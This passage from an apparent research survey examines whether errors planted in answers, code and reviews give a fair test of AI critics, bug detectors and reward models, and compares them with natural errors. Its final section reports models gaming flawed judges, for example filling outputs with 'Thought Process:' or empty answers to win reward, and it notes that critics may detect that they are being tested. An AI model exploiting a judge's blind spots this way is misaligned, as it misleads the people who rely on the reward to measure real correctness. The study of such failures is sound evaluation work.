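The least obvious difference is how well the error fits the surrounding text. A model's own mistake often follows from an assumption that the rest of the answer also builds on. An injector adds an error to an answer whose other sentences fit the correct version, so they may contradict the error.

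Venkat and Anjali (2026) illustrate this in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* with a question about how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. A model writes a database query that counts the rows with that state in the location column, and gets 2. The right answer is 213, because the organisation stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in each site's identifier. The model might go on to name the two sites and remark that the chemical is rare in that state, and every sentence would agree with the data the query returned.

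Suppose the model had run the right query and an injector then changed "213" to "2" in the written answer. A reviewer could find this error by comparing the answer with the query's result, without knowing anything about the organisation.

Venkat and Anjali tested a system that answers questions in this way and withholds an answer if its confidence score is too low. They took correct answers by GPT-5.1 and planted eight kinds of error, each in 60 answers. The system withheld every answer with an invented table, a bad match between two tables, a placeholder such as −1 treated as a real value, or a number that the query hadn't returned. For the other four kinds, which included a wrong time period and an incomplete answer, it relied on a judge and withheld 70% to 90%. But it withheld only 43.7% of the answers that GPT-5.1 had got wrong by itself, and it also withheld 35.7% of the correct ones.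 (Another model decided which answers were correct.)

The figures for planted errors include answers that the system would have withheld even without the error. Of the answers it would have shown unedited, it withheld at least 70% after the edit, for every kind of error. As a rough comparison, if the system would have withheld 35.7% of the naturally wrong answers even had they been right, the mistakes caused it to withhold only about 12% of the rest.

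The type of error probably contributed more to this gap than poor fit between the planted errors and the rest of the answer. The system had a specific check for each planted error, but GPT-5.1 rarely made some of those mistakes on its own. For example, it almost never invented a table. Answers flagged by the checks for bad matches, wrong formulas and misread questions were likely to be wrong, but each of these checks flagged at most 5.5% of ordinary answers. Poor fit can't explain most of the gap because, when an edit changed the query, Venkat and Anjali ran the altered query and had the model rewrite its answer from the new result, so the text and the data agreed.

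A test on planted errors could overstate how well a reviewer catches errors by comparing several attempts at the same question. In one system, nearly all of the useful information in the score came from how far five attempts agreed with one another. Scoring each answer only by the share of attempts that returned the same result ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 72% of the time, compared with 62% for the system's full score. If an injector alters one attempt, the other four still give the right result, so the error stands out. A natural error can appear in all five, because the model may make the same wrong assumption each time.

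### Three test sets for one bug detector

He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, separated the effect of unrealistic errors from that of an unrealistic base rate. They worked with CuBERT, a small language model for code, and trained it to detect places where a programmer had used the wrong variable, as in this function:

```python
def duration(start, end):
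    return end - end
```

The training data contained equal numbers of correct functions and altered copies. A program made the copies by randomly replacing a variable with another one available at that point. The researchers then tried the detector on three test sets.

| Test set | Bugs | Correct functions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Planted in the same way as in training | As many as buggy ones | Nearly perfect |
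| II | Real bugs from projects on GitHub | As many as buggy ones | Precision 7 points lower and catch rate 56 points lower than on set I |
| III | The same real bugs | Far more than buggy ones | Precision of 3% |

The first two sets differ only in their bugs, so the bugs must be the reason the catch rate fell. The detector had learned to find randomly swapped variables and missed more than half of the real bugs. The third set differs from the second only in the amount of correct code. The detector treats each function as before, but it now has more correct code to flag by mistake, so false alarms far outnumber the bugs it catches.

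Another of their experiments provides the numbers to check this with the precision formula. A detector trained only on planted bugs searched 336 functions with real bugs and 61,539 with no known bug. It caught 35.4% of the bugs with a precision of 3.4%, so it flagged about 5.4% of the functions with no known bug. With equal numbers of buggy and correct functions, the same rates would have given a precision of 87%, and a developer who tested the detector only on such balanced data would have had little reason to worry about false alarms.

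Choosing the planted bugs more cleverly didn't solve the problem. Another detector tested by He and colleagues was trained on bugs from BugLab, a system that learns which bugs to plant. It caught about half of the real bugs but had a precision of only 1.2%.

To fix this, they trained the detector first on about 147,000 planted bugs and as many correct functions, then on 626 real bugs among almost 119,000 functions without a known bug. The table compares this with other ways of using the data. Its counts follow from the published precision and catch rates.

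| Training | Functions flagged | Real bugs among them | Precision | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | About 3,470 | 119 | 3% | 35% |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |
| Both in a single stage | About 1,430 | 81 | 6% | 24% |
| Planted bugs, then planted bugs at a low base rate | 59 | 21 | 36% | 6% |
| Planted bugs, then real bugs at a low base rate | 71 | 46 | 65% | 14% |

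A second training stage in which planted bugs were rare made the detector more cautious. Its precision rose from 3% to 36%, but it caught hardly any bugs. Using real bugs in that stage instead raised both its precision and the share of bugs it caught. The base rate was the same, so the improvement must have come from using real bugs. Training on everything in one stage worked badly, apparently because planted bugs outnumbered real ones by more than 200 to 1.

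The planted bugs were still necessary. When trained on 626 real bugs alone, the detector classified every function as correct. For another type, wrong-operator bugs, training on real bugs alone gave 48% precision and a 26% catch rate. Training on planted bugs first raised these to 52% and 44%.

The two-stage detector for variables caught 46 bugs, while the one trained only on planted bugs caught 119. But finding those 119 would have meant reading almost 3,500 reports. Across all possible thresholds for reporting a bug, the average precision of the two-stage detectors was three to four times that of detectors trained only on planted bugs, so the improvement was not just the result of a stricter threshold.

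When He and colleagues ran the detector on 1,118 other projects, it reported 427 problems with variables. They examined 100 of these by hand and found 50 bugs, 10 cases of poor but working code, and 40 false alarms, which is close to the precision measured on the test set. Richter (2022), in *Can we learn from developer mistakes?*, also trained first on many artificial bugs and then on a smaller number of real ones, and nearly doubled an existing model's ability to locate real bugs.

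These detectors were far weaker than today's critics, and the planted bugs were cruder than those a language model can write, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to what would happen now. The comparison would still be useful, because an experimenter with some natural errors can build the same three test sets for any critic.

### Bugs from an agent that was trying to help

A developer can let a model make accidental bugs instead of imitating them. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) used an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to create bugs in 128 software projects in two ways. They either asked it to plant a subtle bug or asked it to think of a new feature and add it without breaking anything. In the second case, they kept the result if an existing test then failed. These bugs are natural errors, since the agent was trying to write working code.

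Most of the requested bugs involved outdated or shared data, or changes to data that another part of the program was still using. The accidental bugs were spread more evenly across types, and their types were closer to those in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real projects. But the prompt for the requested bugs had suggested shared data and unexpected changes to it, so the agent was partly following instructions. A different prompt might have produced a more natural mixture.

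Two of the three models that tried to repair the bugs had more trouble with the accidental ones.

| Model | Requested bugs repaired | Accidental bugs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.4% | 18.5% |

GPT-4o, the weakest of the three, did better on the accidental bugs. The prompt may again be part of the reason, because it specified bugs that careful reading wouldn't reveal and that required a debugger to diagnose.

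The accidental bugs were also slightly better training material. Sonwane and colleagues started with a version of Qwen3-32B, an open model, that was already trained on about 5,600 successful repairs and solved 49.9% of SWE-bench Verified. Training it on another 1,200 repairs of requested bugs left its score unchanged, while training it on the same number of repairs of accidental bugs raised the score to 51.9%, a gain of about ten problems out of 500. In a smaller model, the same extra training on accidental bugs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, although reinforcement learning on those bugs raised it to 42.2%.

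The researchers conclude that accidental bugs are more like the ones people make, but their measurements of size and difficulty support the opposite.

| | SWE-bench Verified | Requested bugs | Accidental bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average files changed | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Average net lines added | 5.6 | 12.4 | 415.9 |
| Share that Claude Sonnet 4 repaired | 70.8% | 54.6% | 41.4% |

The size comparison is inexact because the SWE-bench Verified figures measure the repair, while those for the agent's bugs measure the change that introduced the bug. A 400-line feature could contain a mistake that takes one line to fix, and human programmers write large features too. The agent's changes were large partly because the instructions required a complex change to at least two files. More than half of the lines the agent wrote were documentation.

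Some of the accidental bugs may not be bugs. In one published example, the agent added a technology category to Faker, a library that generates made-up names, addresses and other data. A test that compared the categories with a fixed list then failed, and the resulting bug report describes the new category as the problem. In another example, a test failed with the message "congrats, you improved a contrast!" because a colour scheme had become easier to read than the recorded version. A developer would probably have updated both tests and kept the changes. Nobody has reported how many of the bugs are like this, but such cases would make the set harder to solve without making it more natural.

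Errors that a model makes by accident are natural, but a collection of them isn't necessarily representative, partly because the mistakes depend on the task. An agent that invents large features will make different mistakes from one that fixes a problem a user reported, so a developer who wants a particular kind of natural error has to give the agent the kind of work that produces it.

### Spotting the edit instead of the error

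Training on tampered answers rewards a critic for pointing to the altered passage. The critic can use any clue that distinguishes that passage, including clues unrelated to the error. A critic that relies on these unrelated clues will do well on other tampered answers but badly on natural errors, which lack those clues.

In *DeepMutants*, Richter and Wehrheim (2021) examined training data that contained an obvious clue of this kind. Earlier researchers had planted bugs by replacing an operator with any other operator. In Java, this could turn the condition `count < limit` into `count * limit`, which isn't a valid condition. A detector can learn to notice such invalid code without learning anything about the mistakes programmers make. Richter and Wehrheim compared these bugs with a stricter kind, made by replacing an operator only with a similar one, such as `<` with `<=`. They trained one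 detector on each kind and measured how often each detector classified code correctly.

| Trained on | Tested on any operator | Tested on similar operators | Tested on real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any operator | 89% | 67% | 54% |
| Similar operators | 70% | 73% | 60% |

Half of the code in each test was correct, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The first detector was right 89% of the time on the kind of bug it was trained on, but barely better than chance on 284 real bugs and their fixes. Each detector did best on bugs from the injector that produced its training data, which suggests that each had learned some patterns specific to that injector.

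Subtler edits can leave traces too. A language model generates text by repeatedly picking a likely next word, so even its mistakes consist mostly of words to which it gave a high probability. A person or another model editing the answer may insert a word to which the original model would have given a low probability. A critic built from the original model could then find the edit by looking for improbable words, even if it couldn't identify what was wrong with the answer. This clue would be much weaker for the model's own mistakes.

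Surprise can be a legitimate clue to some natural errors. Richter and Wehrheim cite earlier work which found that language models assign a lower probability to buggy code than to the corrected version, even when a programmer made the mistake by accident. But a critic may rely on surprise more than natural errors justify. Larger edits may add to this problem. Ibrahimzada and colleagues expected that changing code in several places would make a model's internal representation of it less like that of the original and the bug easier to detect. They therefore edited only statements that received little attention.

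Sham edits are the most direct way to measure this effect. Suppose an experimenter takes 300 correct answers, plants an error in 100, rewords a passage in another 100 without making it wrong, and leaves the rest alone. A critic might give these results:

| Answers | Edited | Contains a planted error | Critic objects to the chosen passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Yes | Yes | 70 of 100 |
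| Sham edits | Yes | No | 45 of 100 |
| Untouched | No | No | 5 of 100 |

Compared with the untouched answers, the planted errors seem to account for 65 of the 70 objections. Comparison with the sham edits shows that 40 of those 65 are due to the editing alone, which leaves 25 that depend on the error. This comparison is fair only if the same injector makes both kinds of edit, with the same instructions about length and style. Ghafouri's judges hardly reacted to sham edits, but some of those edits were as small as an extra zero after a decimal, so the result doesn't rule out a reaction to a rewritten sentence. The judges also had not been trained on tampered records.

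Another safeguard is to use matched pairs, where the experimenter shows a critic a right and a wrong version of the same passage and asks which is wrong. This controls for topic and difficulty, but if the injector wrote only the wrong version, the critic can still choose whichever looks edited. The injector should therefore rewrite both. Chi and Wang's logic stories come close to this, because the same process turned the correct and the faulty derivation into ordinary sentences. Venkat and Anjali had the model rewrite answers after altering a query but left the wording of their controls unchanged, so we can't tell from their results whether rewriting alone would have led the system to withhold more answers.

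A tampering classifier, which predicts whether somebody has edited an answer, can find traces of editing that the experimenter hasn't thought of. McAleese and colleagues' classifiers improved with size, but the larger ones may have recognized the bugs themselves rather than traces of editing. Training a classifier to distinguish sham edits from untouched answers would avoid this ambiguity, since neither set contains a planted error. If it did better than chance, the editing must have left a trace. The experimenter would still need to check whether the critic uses that trace, and a larger critic might find a trace that a small classifier missed.

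A capable model might also detect that it is being tested. In ordinary work, a careful answer rarely contains a single strange sentence, and some of the referees in Schroter and colleagues' study worked out that somebody had corrupted the papers they were reading. A critic that expected exactly one planted error might search until it found one and then stop. There is little direct evidence on how often language models detect these tests, or how much it changes their reviews.

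### Rankings based on unrealistic errors

Defenders of planted errors can reply that a test needn't resemble the real task. An eye chart looks nothing like a road, but people who can read its smallest letters also tend to see road signs better. Similarly, a developer choosing between two critics only needs to know which will catch more natural errors, not exactly how many each will catch. Unrealistic errors would be good enough for this if critics ranked in the same order on them as on natural errors.

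Li and colleagues compared two detectors on their planning problems, and the same one ranked first on both planted and natural errors. It combined several specialised agents, while the other used a single prompt. The agents raised no objection to 85% of the correct solutions, compared with 48% for the single prompt. Their first report named the right broad category for 77% of the planted errors, compared with 72%. On the models' own solutions, where the errors were natural, the agents scored 0.62 and the single prompt 0.52 on a scale that combines precision and catch rate. The agents also did better on every measure when the researchers built both detectors from a different model. But with only two detectors, the rankings on planted and natural errors would agree half the time by chance.

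*DeepMutants* shows that the choice of planted errors can reverse a ranking of detectors. It compared two detectors, each trained on bugs from a different injector. The first injector could replace any operator with any other, and the second was stricter. On bugs from the first injector, the detector trained on such bugs scored 89% and the other scored 70%. On real bugs, the same detector scored 54% and the other scored 60%. The test with stricter planted bugs ranked the two in the same order as the real bugs did. This is an extreme case, because each detector had an advantage on the test that used the injector it was trained on. A critic trained on a company's planted errors would have the same advantage in a test that used the same injector.

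Richter and Wehrheim also found that, in one case, extra training improved a detector's score on planted bugs but lowered its score on real ones. They first trained the detector to locate wrongly used variables, using bugs in which a language model had chosen replacement variables that suited the surrounding code. Further training on two million bugs with random replacements raised the share of planted bugs it located from 49% to 85%, but the share of 118 real bugs it located fell from 33% to 24%, or about ten fewer bugs. For two other types of bug, the same extra training improved both scores.

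Software testers have studied this question for longer. They use mutants, which are copies of a program with small, automatically generated changes, to compare sets of tests. A set's mutation score is the share of mutants it detects. Andrews (2005) concluded from the data then available that mutants were similar to real faults, whereas faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. The bugs that CriticGPT's contractors planted were likewise harder to detect than the bugs raters had caught.

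*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared 230,000 mutants with 357 real faults from five Java programs. Developers usually add or change a test when they fix a fault, so the researchers could compare the tests with and without that change. For 73% of the faults, the tests that exposed the fault also detected mutants that the earlier tests had missed. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger types of mutant, and the researchers found no suitable mutant for the remaining 17%. Sets of tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after allowing for how much of the code they ran.

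This supports using mutants for ranking, but the 17% could affect a close comparison. If two sets of tests differ only in how well they detect faults of that kind, their mutation scores will be the same.

Mutants written by language models vary widely in how closely they behave like real bugs. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) measured this with the Ochiai coefficient, which compares the tests that a mutant and a real bug fail. It is the number of tests both fail, divided by the square root of the product of the total each fails. If a mutant fails nine tests, a real bug fails four, and they have three in common, the coefficient is 3/√(9 × 4), or 50%. The averages ranged from 17.7% to 59.8% depending on the model and the method, so using a language model doesn't guarantee realistic bugs.

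Mutation scores may agree with real fault detection partly because both rise with the number of tests. A set of 1,000 tests will usually detect more mutants and more real faults than a set of ten, even if its individual tests are no better. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) cites research that found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and real fault detection once the number of tests was held constant. Ignoring the number of tests can still be reasonable when choosing between complete test suites. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) compared suites written by different language models without adjusting for size, and found mutation scores a useful indicator of which would detect more real bugs.

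A critic can catch more errors by making more complaints. Tests with planted errors and tests with natural errors could therefore both rank the critic that makes the most complaints first, even if another critic understood the answers better. To find out whether planted errors can identify the better critic, an experimenter would need to compare critics that make the same number of complaints per answer, then check whether natural errors produce the same ranking.

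## Whether training on planted errors carries over

A critic trained on planted errors may learn only what the injector's errors look like, not what makes an answer wrong. Testing it on more planted errors can't show which it has learned, so the useful evidence comes from models that were trained on planted errors and then tested on natural ones.

Planted errors are most attractive as training data where natural ones are scarce. For *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,161 reviews from NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, by hand and found 20 false or unsupported statements about the papers. At that rate, collecting 1,000 natural errors would require checking about 58,000 reviews. An injector can write as many errors as the developer will pay for. Each comes with a label and the correct sentence it replaced. The two sentences share a topic and much of their wording,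 so a critic can learn from the difference between them.

A model's own errors also have drawbacks as training material. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), which concerns models that reason about sound recordings, explains that a developer can collect a natural faulty explanation only when the model answers wrongly and writes out its reasoning. The paper also reports negative log-likelihood, which is higher for text the model is less likely to produce. The model's own faulty explanations scored 0.767, and planted ones scored 2.510. The researchers suggest that training on the model's own faulty explanations adds little new information and may reinforce existing mistakes. Correct explanations from another dataset scored 2.173, so a high score did not necessarily mean that an explanation was faulty.

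### Critics, step scorers and self-correction

Suppose a solution contains the line "9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252", when the right sum is 96,252. Planted errors like this one can train a critic to write that the sum is wrong, or a process reward model to give the line a low score. They can also train a model to correct itself by noticing the mistake in a line it has just written and continuing from the right number.

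Self-correction differs from the other two skills because the model reviewing the work also made the natural errors. A model that wrongly computes the sum as 106,252 may get the same answer when it checks.

### Models that caught planted errors but missed natural ones

The strongest negative result comes from *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025). They borrowed their method from self-driving cars. A car that had learned only from good driving drifted until it straddled the lane line. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's view during training and teaching the system to steer back.

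The researchers used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-Math, gemma-3 and Llama-3.2. The two tasks were multiplying random four-digit numbers and playing Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid, where each move had to fill a square that could hold only one number.

The researchers trained two copies of each model for each task. The first copy learned only from correct solutions. For the second copy, a program planted one to four errors in a fifth of the solutions. After each error, it added "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The second copy was trained to write the admission and the correction but not the wrong step, so it wasn't learning to make mistakes.

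The planted multiplication errors imitated mistakes that trained models had made, such as forgetting a carry or getting one digit wrong. To check the imitation, the researchers took 100 solutions in which the first copy of each model had made a natural error, and had the injector write 10,000 wrong versions of each faulty step. At least one version matched the natural error exactly in 95.3% of cases for Qwen2.5, 96.0% for Llama-3.2 and 99.0% for gemma-3. For 70% of Qwen2.5's errors, more than 15% of the injector's versions matched exactly.

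They then tested whether the second copy could recognise errors. They cut off a solution right after its first wrong step and had the second copy continue it, counting the error as recognised only if the copy acknowledged it in the next step. The planted errors came from the injector and the natural ones from the first copy.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
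|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

The last row shows the mildest result, but recognising an error didn't always lead to a correction. Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the planted multiplication errors but only 40% of the natural ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time.

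In multiplication, the training raised the accuracy of the models' final answers by less than five percentage points. In Sudoku, accuracy rose by about ten points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 and not at all for gemma-3. The Sudoku gains are hard to explain by self-correction, at least for Qwen2.5, which recognised few natural errors.

### Why covering the errors was not enough

The coverage test checked whether the injector could produce the same mistakes a model had made, at the same steps. In training, the injector chose its steps at random, so most of its errors probably fell where the model would have been right. The training data could therefore contain the kinds of errors models make, but at steps where they usually don't make them.

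The source of an error would matter if the model checks a step by comparing it with the answer it would have given. For example, a model that correctly adds 9,872 and 86,380 gets 96,252, so it detects a conflict when the injector writes 106,252. If the model itself gets 106,252, there is no conflict to detect, even though the text is identical. Wu and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to errors that depend on their context, but they leave the exact mechanism open.

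They had first suspected that checking a multiplication step was as hard as doing it, so they added Sudoku, where moves are much easier to check than to find. Recognition still fell from 94% to 8%. However, they measured the injector's coverage only for multiplication. The planted Sudoku errors may have differed from natural ones in type as well as location, so the Sudoku result is weaker evidence than the two multiplication results that coverage is not enough.

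A separate critic can do the calculation differently from the model that wrote the answer, and a larger critic may have knowledge that model lacks. So the result for small models correcting themselves doesn't predict how well a large, separate critic would do. But separate models can miss the same errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty automated rewards, cites a finding that the verdicts of nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent votes.

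The training method matters as well. Wu and colleagues trained their models to imitate written corrections. *Pigeonholing* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train models to solve problems despite wrong answers earlier in the conversation. When the conversation contained errors attributed to the model, training with planted errors raised accuracy by an average of 43% over the same reinforcement learning without them. This doesn't contradict the negative result, because recovery from a planted wrong answer is easier to bring about than noticing a fresh mistake, but it suggests that learning by imitation may partly explain that result.

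### Planted errors against natural errors with doubtful labels

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, had more success with a critic for agents that operate computers and phones. Before each click or keystroke, the critic decides whether the proposed action is right. Recordings of people and agents using software contain few labelled mistakes, so the researchers used a program to turn correct actions into mistakes, such as typing before clicking on the text box, choosing the wrong button, repeating a click that had already worked, or ending the task too early.

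The test used natural errors from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that can read screenshots. The model proposed 738 actions, and people judged whether each would advance the task. The researchers compared two training sets that shared the same 50,000 correct actions. One added 50,000 constructed errors, and the other added 50,000 actions that GPT-4o had labelled as wrong.

| Critic | Correct verdicts on 738 natural actions |
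|---|---|
| Before training | 58.3% |
| Trained with errors labelled by GPT-4o | 55.4% |
| Trained with constructed errors | 60.0% |

Training on the constructed errors produced 34 more correct verdicts than training on the labelled ones, but only 13 more than no training, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers' final critic, trained on about 310,000 examples with a further stage of reinforcement learning, reached 68.0%, almost the same as GPT-5.

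The comparison depends on the quality of the labels. GPT-4o's verdicts were right for only 62.2% of the test actions, so many of the actions it labelled as wrong may have been fine. The result shows that planted errors with dependable labels can be better training data than natural errors with poor labels, but not how they compare with natural errors that have good labels. In BugPilot, where tests confirmed both the accidental and the requested bugs, the accidental ones were slightly better training data.

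### Critics that learned from an opponent

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, trained a critic of mathematical reasoning against an injector, a model that tried to fool it. Both began as copies of Qwen2.5-7B. The injector altered one correct step in a solution, and a third model tried several times to finish the solution from each version of the step. The altered step counted as an error only if the original led to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered one never did. The critic earned a reward for catching the error, and the injector earned one if the critic missed it.

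Before this contest, the critic was trained on natural errors from PRM800K, a collection of model-written solutions whose steps people had labelled. The bug detectors built by He and colleagues did best when trained in the opposite order, on planted bugs first and then on real ones.

All three test sets contained steps that people had marked as right or wrong in solutions written by models. On ProcessBench, the critic's average accuracy rose from 70.8% before the contest to 77.7% after two rounds. For the other two sets, the published results give separate figures for correct and wrong steps.

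| Test set | Stage | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Before the contest | 67.8% | 74.2% |
| PRM800K | After two rounds | 74.8% | 76.9% |
| DeltaBench | Before the contest | 45.9% | 64.0% |
| DeltaBench | After two rounds | 68.2% | 52.8% |

Most of the improvement on PRM800K came from fewer false alarms. On DeltaBench, which includes much longer solutions, the critic caught fewer errors than before, and its average rose only because it accepted many more correct steps. That may still be worthwhile for a critic that reviews mostly correct work, but it isn't evidence that training on planted errors taught the critic to find more naturally occurring errors.

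The strength of the critic the injector played against also mattered. After the first round, the injector fooled the new critic only 13.2% of the time, and training on those games lowered the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench from 76.8% to 72.0%. The same injector fooled the original, weaker critic 32.5% of the time, and training on those games produced the final accuracy of 77.7%.

Chen and colleagues didn't train a comparison critic on an equal number of additional natural errors, so the gain could come from more practice rather than from the errors being planted. McAleese and colleagues' test of CriticGPT without tampered answers had the same weakness.

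### From logic stories to natural mistakes

Chi and Wang also tested their process reward models on errors that had not been planted. In one test, a language model wrote eight answers to each logic problem, and the process reward model chose one. Training on logic stories with planted errors raised the average score from 0.528 to 0.591 with Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.567 to 0.615 with Qwen-2.5-7B. The best comparison models, trained on other step-by-step data, averaged 0.575 and 0.610.

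The advantage over the best comparison model was tiny for Qwen, and the comparison models were clearly better on some kinds of problem. On object-tracking problems, for example, the new Llama scorer got 0.396 and one trained on other data got 0.488. These scorers differed in several ways besides their training errors, so the test can't isolate the effect of planting.

The other test, ProcessBench, used mathematics instead of logic. The model has to find the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines performance on faulty and correct solutions, the Llama scorer rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 after 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000. The continued rise suggests that some of what the scorer learned from the logic stories carried over to mathematics. But 19.2 is a poor score, and some of the increase may come from learning how to do the task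 rather than how to recognise errors.

### Twenty genuine errors and 250 false alarms

Lin and colleagues came closest to a test in ordinary use. They had a language model rewrite individual sentences in human reviews to contain false statements about the paper, then trained Qwen3-32B to recognise the altered reviews. The training data came from reviews for ICLR, another machine learning conference, and included none of the natural errors.

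On the 1,161 NeurIPS reviews, the detector caught all 20 natural errors, with a false alarm rate of 22.1%. With so few errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be as low as about 83%. If each error was in a different review, the detector also flagged about 252 of the 1,141 sound reviews, so only about 7% of its warnings were right. An editor could use it to cut the number of reviews to check by about three-quarters, but couldn't rely on any single warning.

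Its performance on planted errors gave little indication of this. In a balanced test, a version trained on NeurIPS reviews had a precision of 96% and a catch rate of 85%, which implies a false alarm rate of about 4%. But the researchers had chosen reviews for that test whose main points agreed with the conference's summary of the reviews. Ordinary reviews do not always agree with the summary, and some quote exaggerated claims from the paper under review, which the detector can wrongly flag as the reviewer's own errors.

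The detector was trained on errors planted by Qwen, but it did nearly as well on test errors planted by Mistral and Llama models as on Qwen's, so it hadn't merely learned patterns specific to Qwen. However, in every version a machine wrote the false sentences and people wrote the true ones, so the detector might still have learned to recognise machine-written text.

*Lost in Speech* (Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) shows that this risk is real. The researchers trained detectors on news articles that language models had altered to include falsehoods. The detectors, which saw no source article or other evidence, then judged 290 false stories debunked by a Kazakh fact-checking organisation and as many true articles. Their scores of 0.82 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect, suggest that the training transferred to text written by people. However, analysis of the Russian texts found that the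 detectors were picking up signs of machine writing as well as falsehood, to an extent that varied between models.

Signs of machine writing are unlikely to explain the whole result, because people wrote both the true and the false stories. The false stories are not natural errors in the sense used here, because some of their writers were presumably trying to deceive. If a language model writes both the correct and the faulty answers that a critic judges, machine style doesn't distinguish them, although traces of editing still might.

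The scores in these experiments can't be ranked against one another. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) survey methods for detecting false statements by language models. They treat a score as depending on both the detector and the test, partly because how researchers obtain the errors determines which clues a detector can use.

### When the critic supplies the reward

When a critic's verdicts serve as rewards for another model, the errors it misses can become more common, as they do with human raters in RLHF. How much harm this does depends on whether the misses follow a pattern. Let *r* again be the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, and suppose every answer that the critic passes earns the same reward. A correct answer earns it with probability 1 − *f* and a faulty one with probability 1 − *r*. The advantage of being correct is therefore

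> (1 − *f*) − (1 − *r*) = *r* − *f*

If the critic's mistakes are random, the model should still improve as long as *r* is larger than *f*, though more slowly. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves an advantage of only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong.

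A model can learn to produce whatever a critic reliably overlooks, but it can't learn to exploit the critic's random mistakes. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) showed this by planting faults in the checker itself. Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained on arithmetic with a correct checker got 85.6% of the problems right. When the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. When it accepted wrong answers that began with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

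Critics trained on planted errors are likely to have blind spots of this kind, because their training doesn't include any type of error that the injector never plants. CriticGPT learned to leave out types of bug that were rare among the planted ones. Suppose a critic catches every error except invented studies, which are very rare at first. The table shows what might happen to 1,000 answers if the critic raises no false alarms and training doesn't change the number of correct answers.

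| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 800 | 800 |
| Answers with errors the critic catches | 198 | 20 |
| Answers with invented studies | 2 | 180 |
| Answers the critic approves | 802 | 980 |
| Catch rate | 99% | 10% |

The critic hasn't changed, but its catch rate has fallen from 99% to 10% because the model now makes different errors. A developer who kept testing the critic on the original answers would still measure 99%. The approval rate would rise from 80% to 98%, as if the model were improving.

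Real judges have failed in similar ways. Gupta and Joshi describe one that tended to approve any answer that began with a phrase typical of careful reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Retraining that judge on the inputs that had fooled it prevented the collapses, but a new search still found inputs that fooled the retrained versions between about 9% and 31% of the time.

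Catch rates can also fall without any such trick. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a checker without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The study didn't train a model against the checker, and Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how much tests on fixed answers underestimate the problem during training. The evidence they review comes mostly from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

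One response is to train the critic on natural failures from the start. *OSReward* (2026) presents OS-Shepherd, which judges computer-use agents and was trained on a large collection of real runs, including many failures. Its base model had approved almost everything. Ordinary training corrected most of this, and the researchers then used reinforcement learning on failed runs that the judge still marked as successful. They concentrated on these because rewarding a false success directly reinforces the wrong behaviour.

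Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring the critic's misses and false alarms on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training, whatever the critic learned from, and tracking a trusted measure of correctness alongside the reward. Planting errors in the model's latest answers would keep the test's style up to date, but the injector would still choose the errors. In the example with invented studies, the developer would learn more by having experts check 100 answers that the critic had approved. The experts would probably find no faulty answers before training and would find about 18 afterwards.
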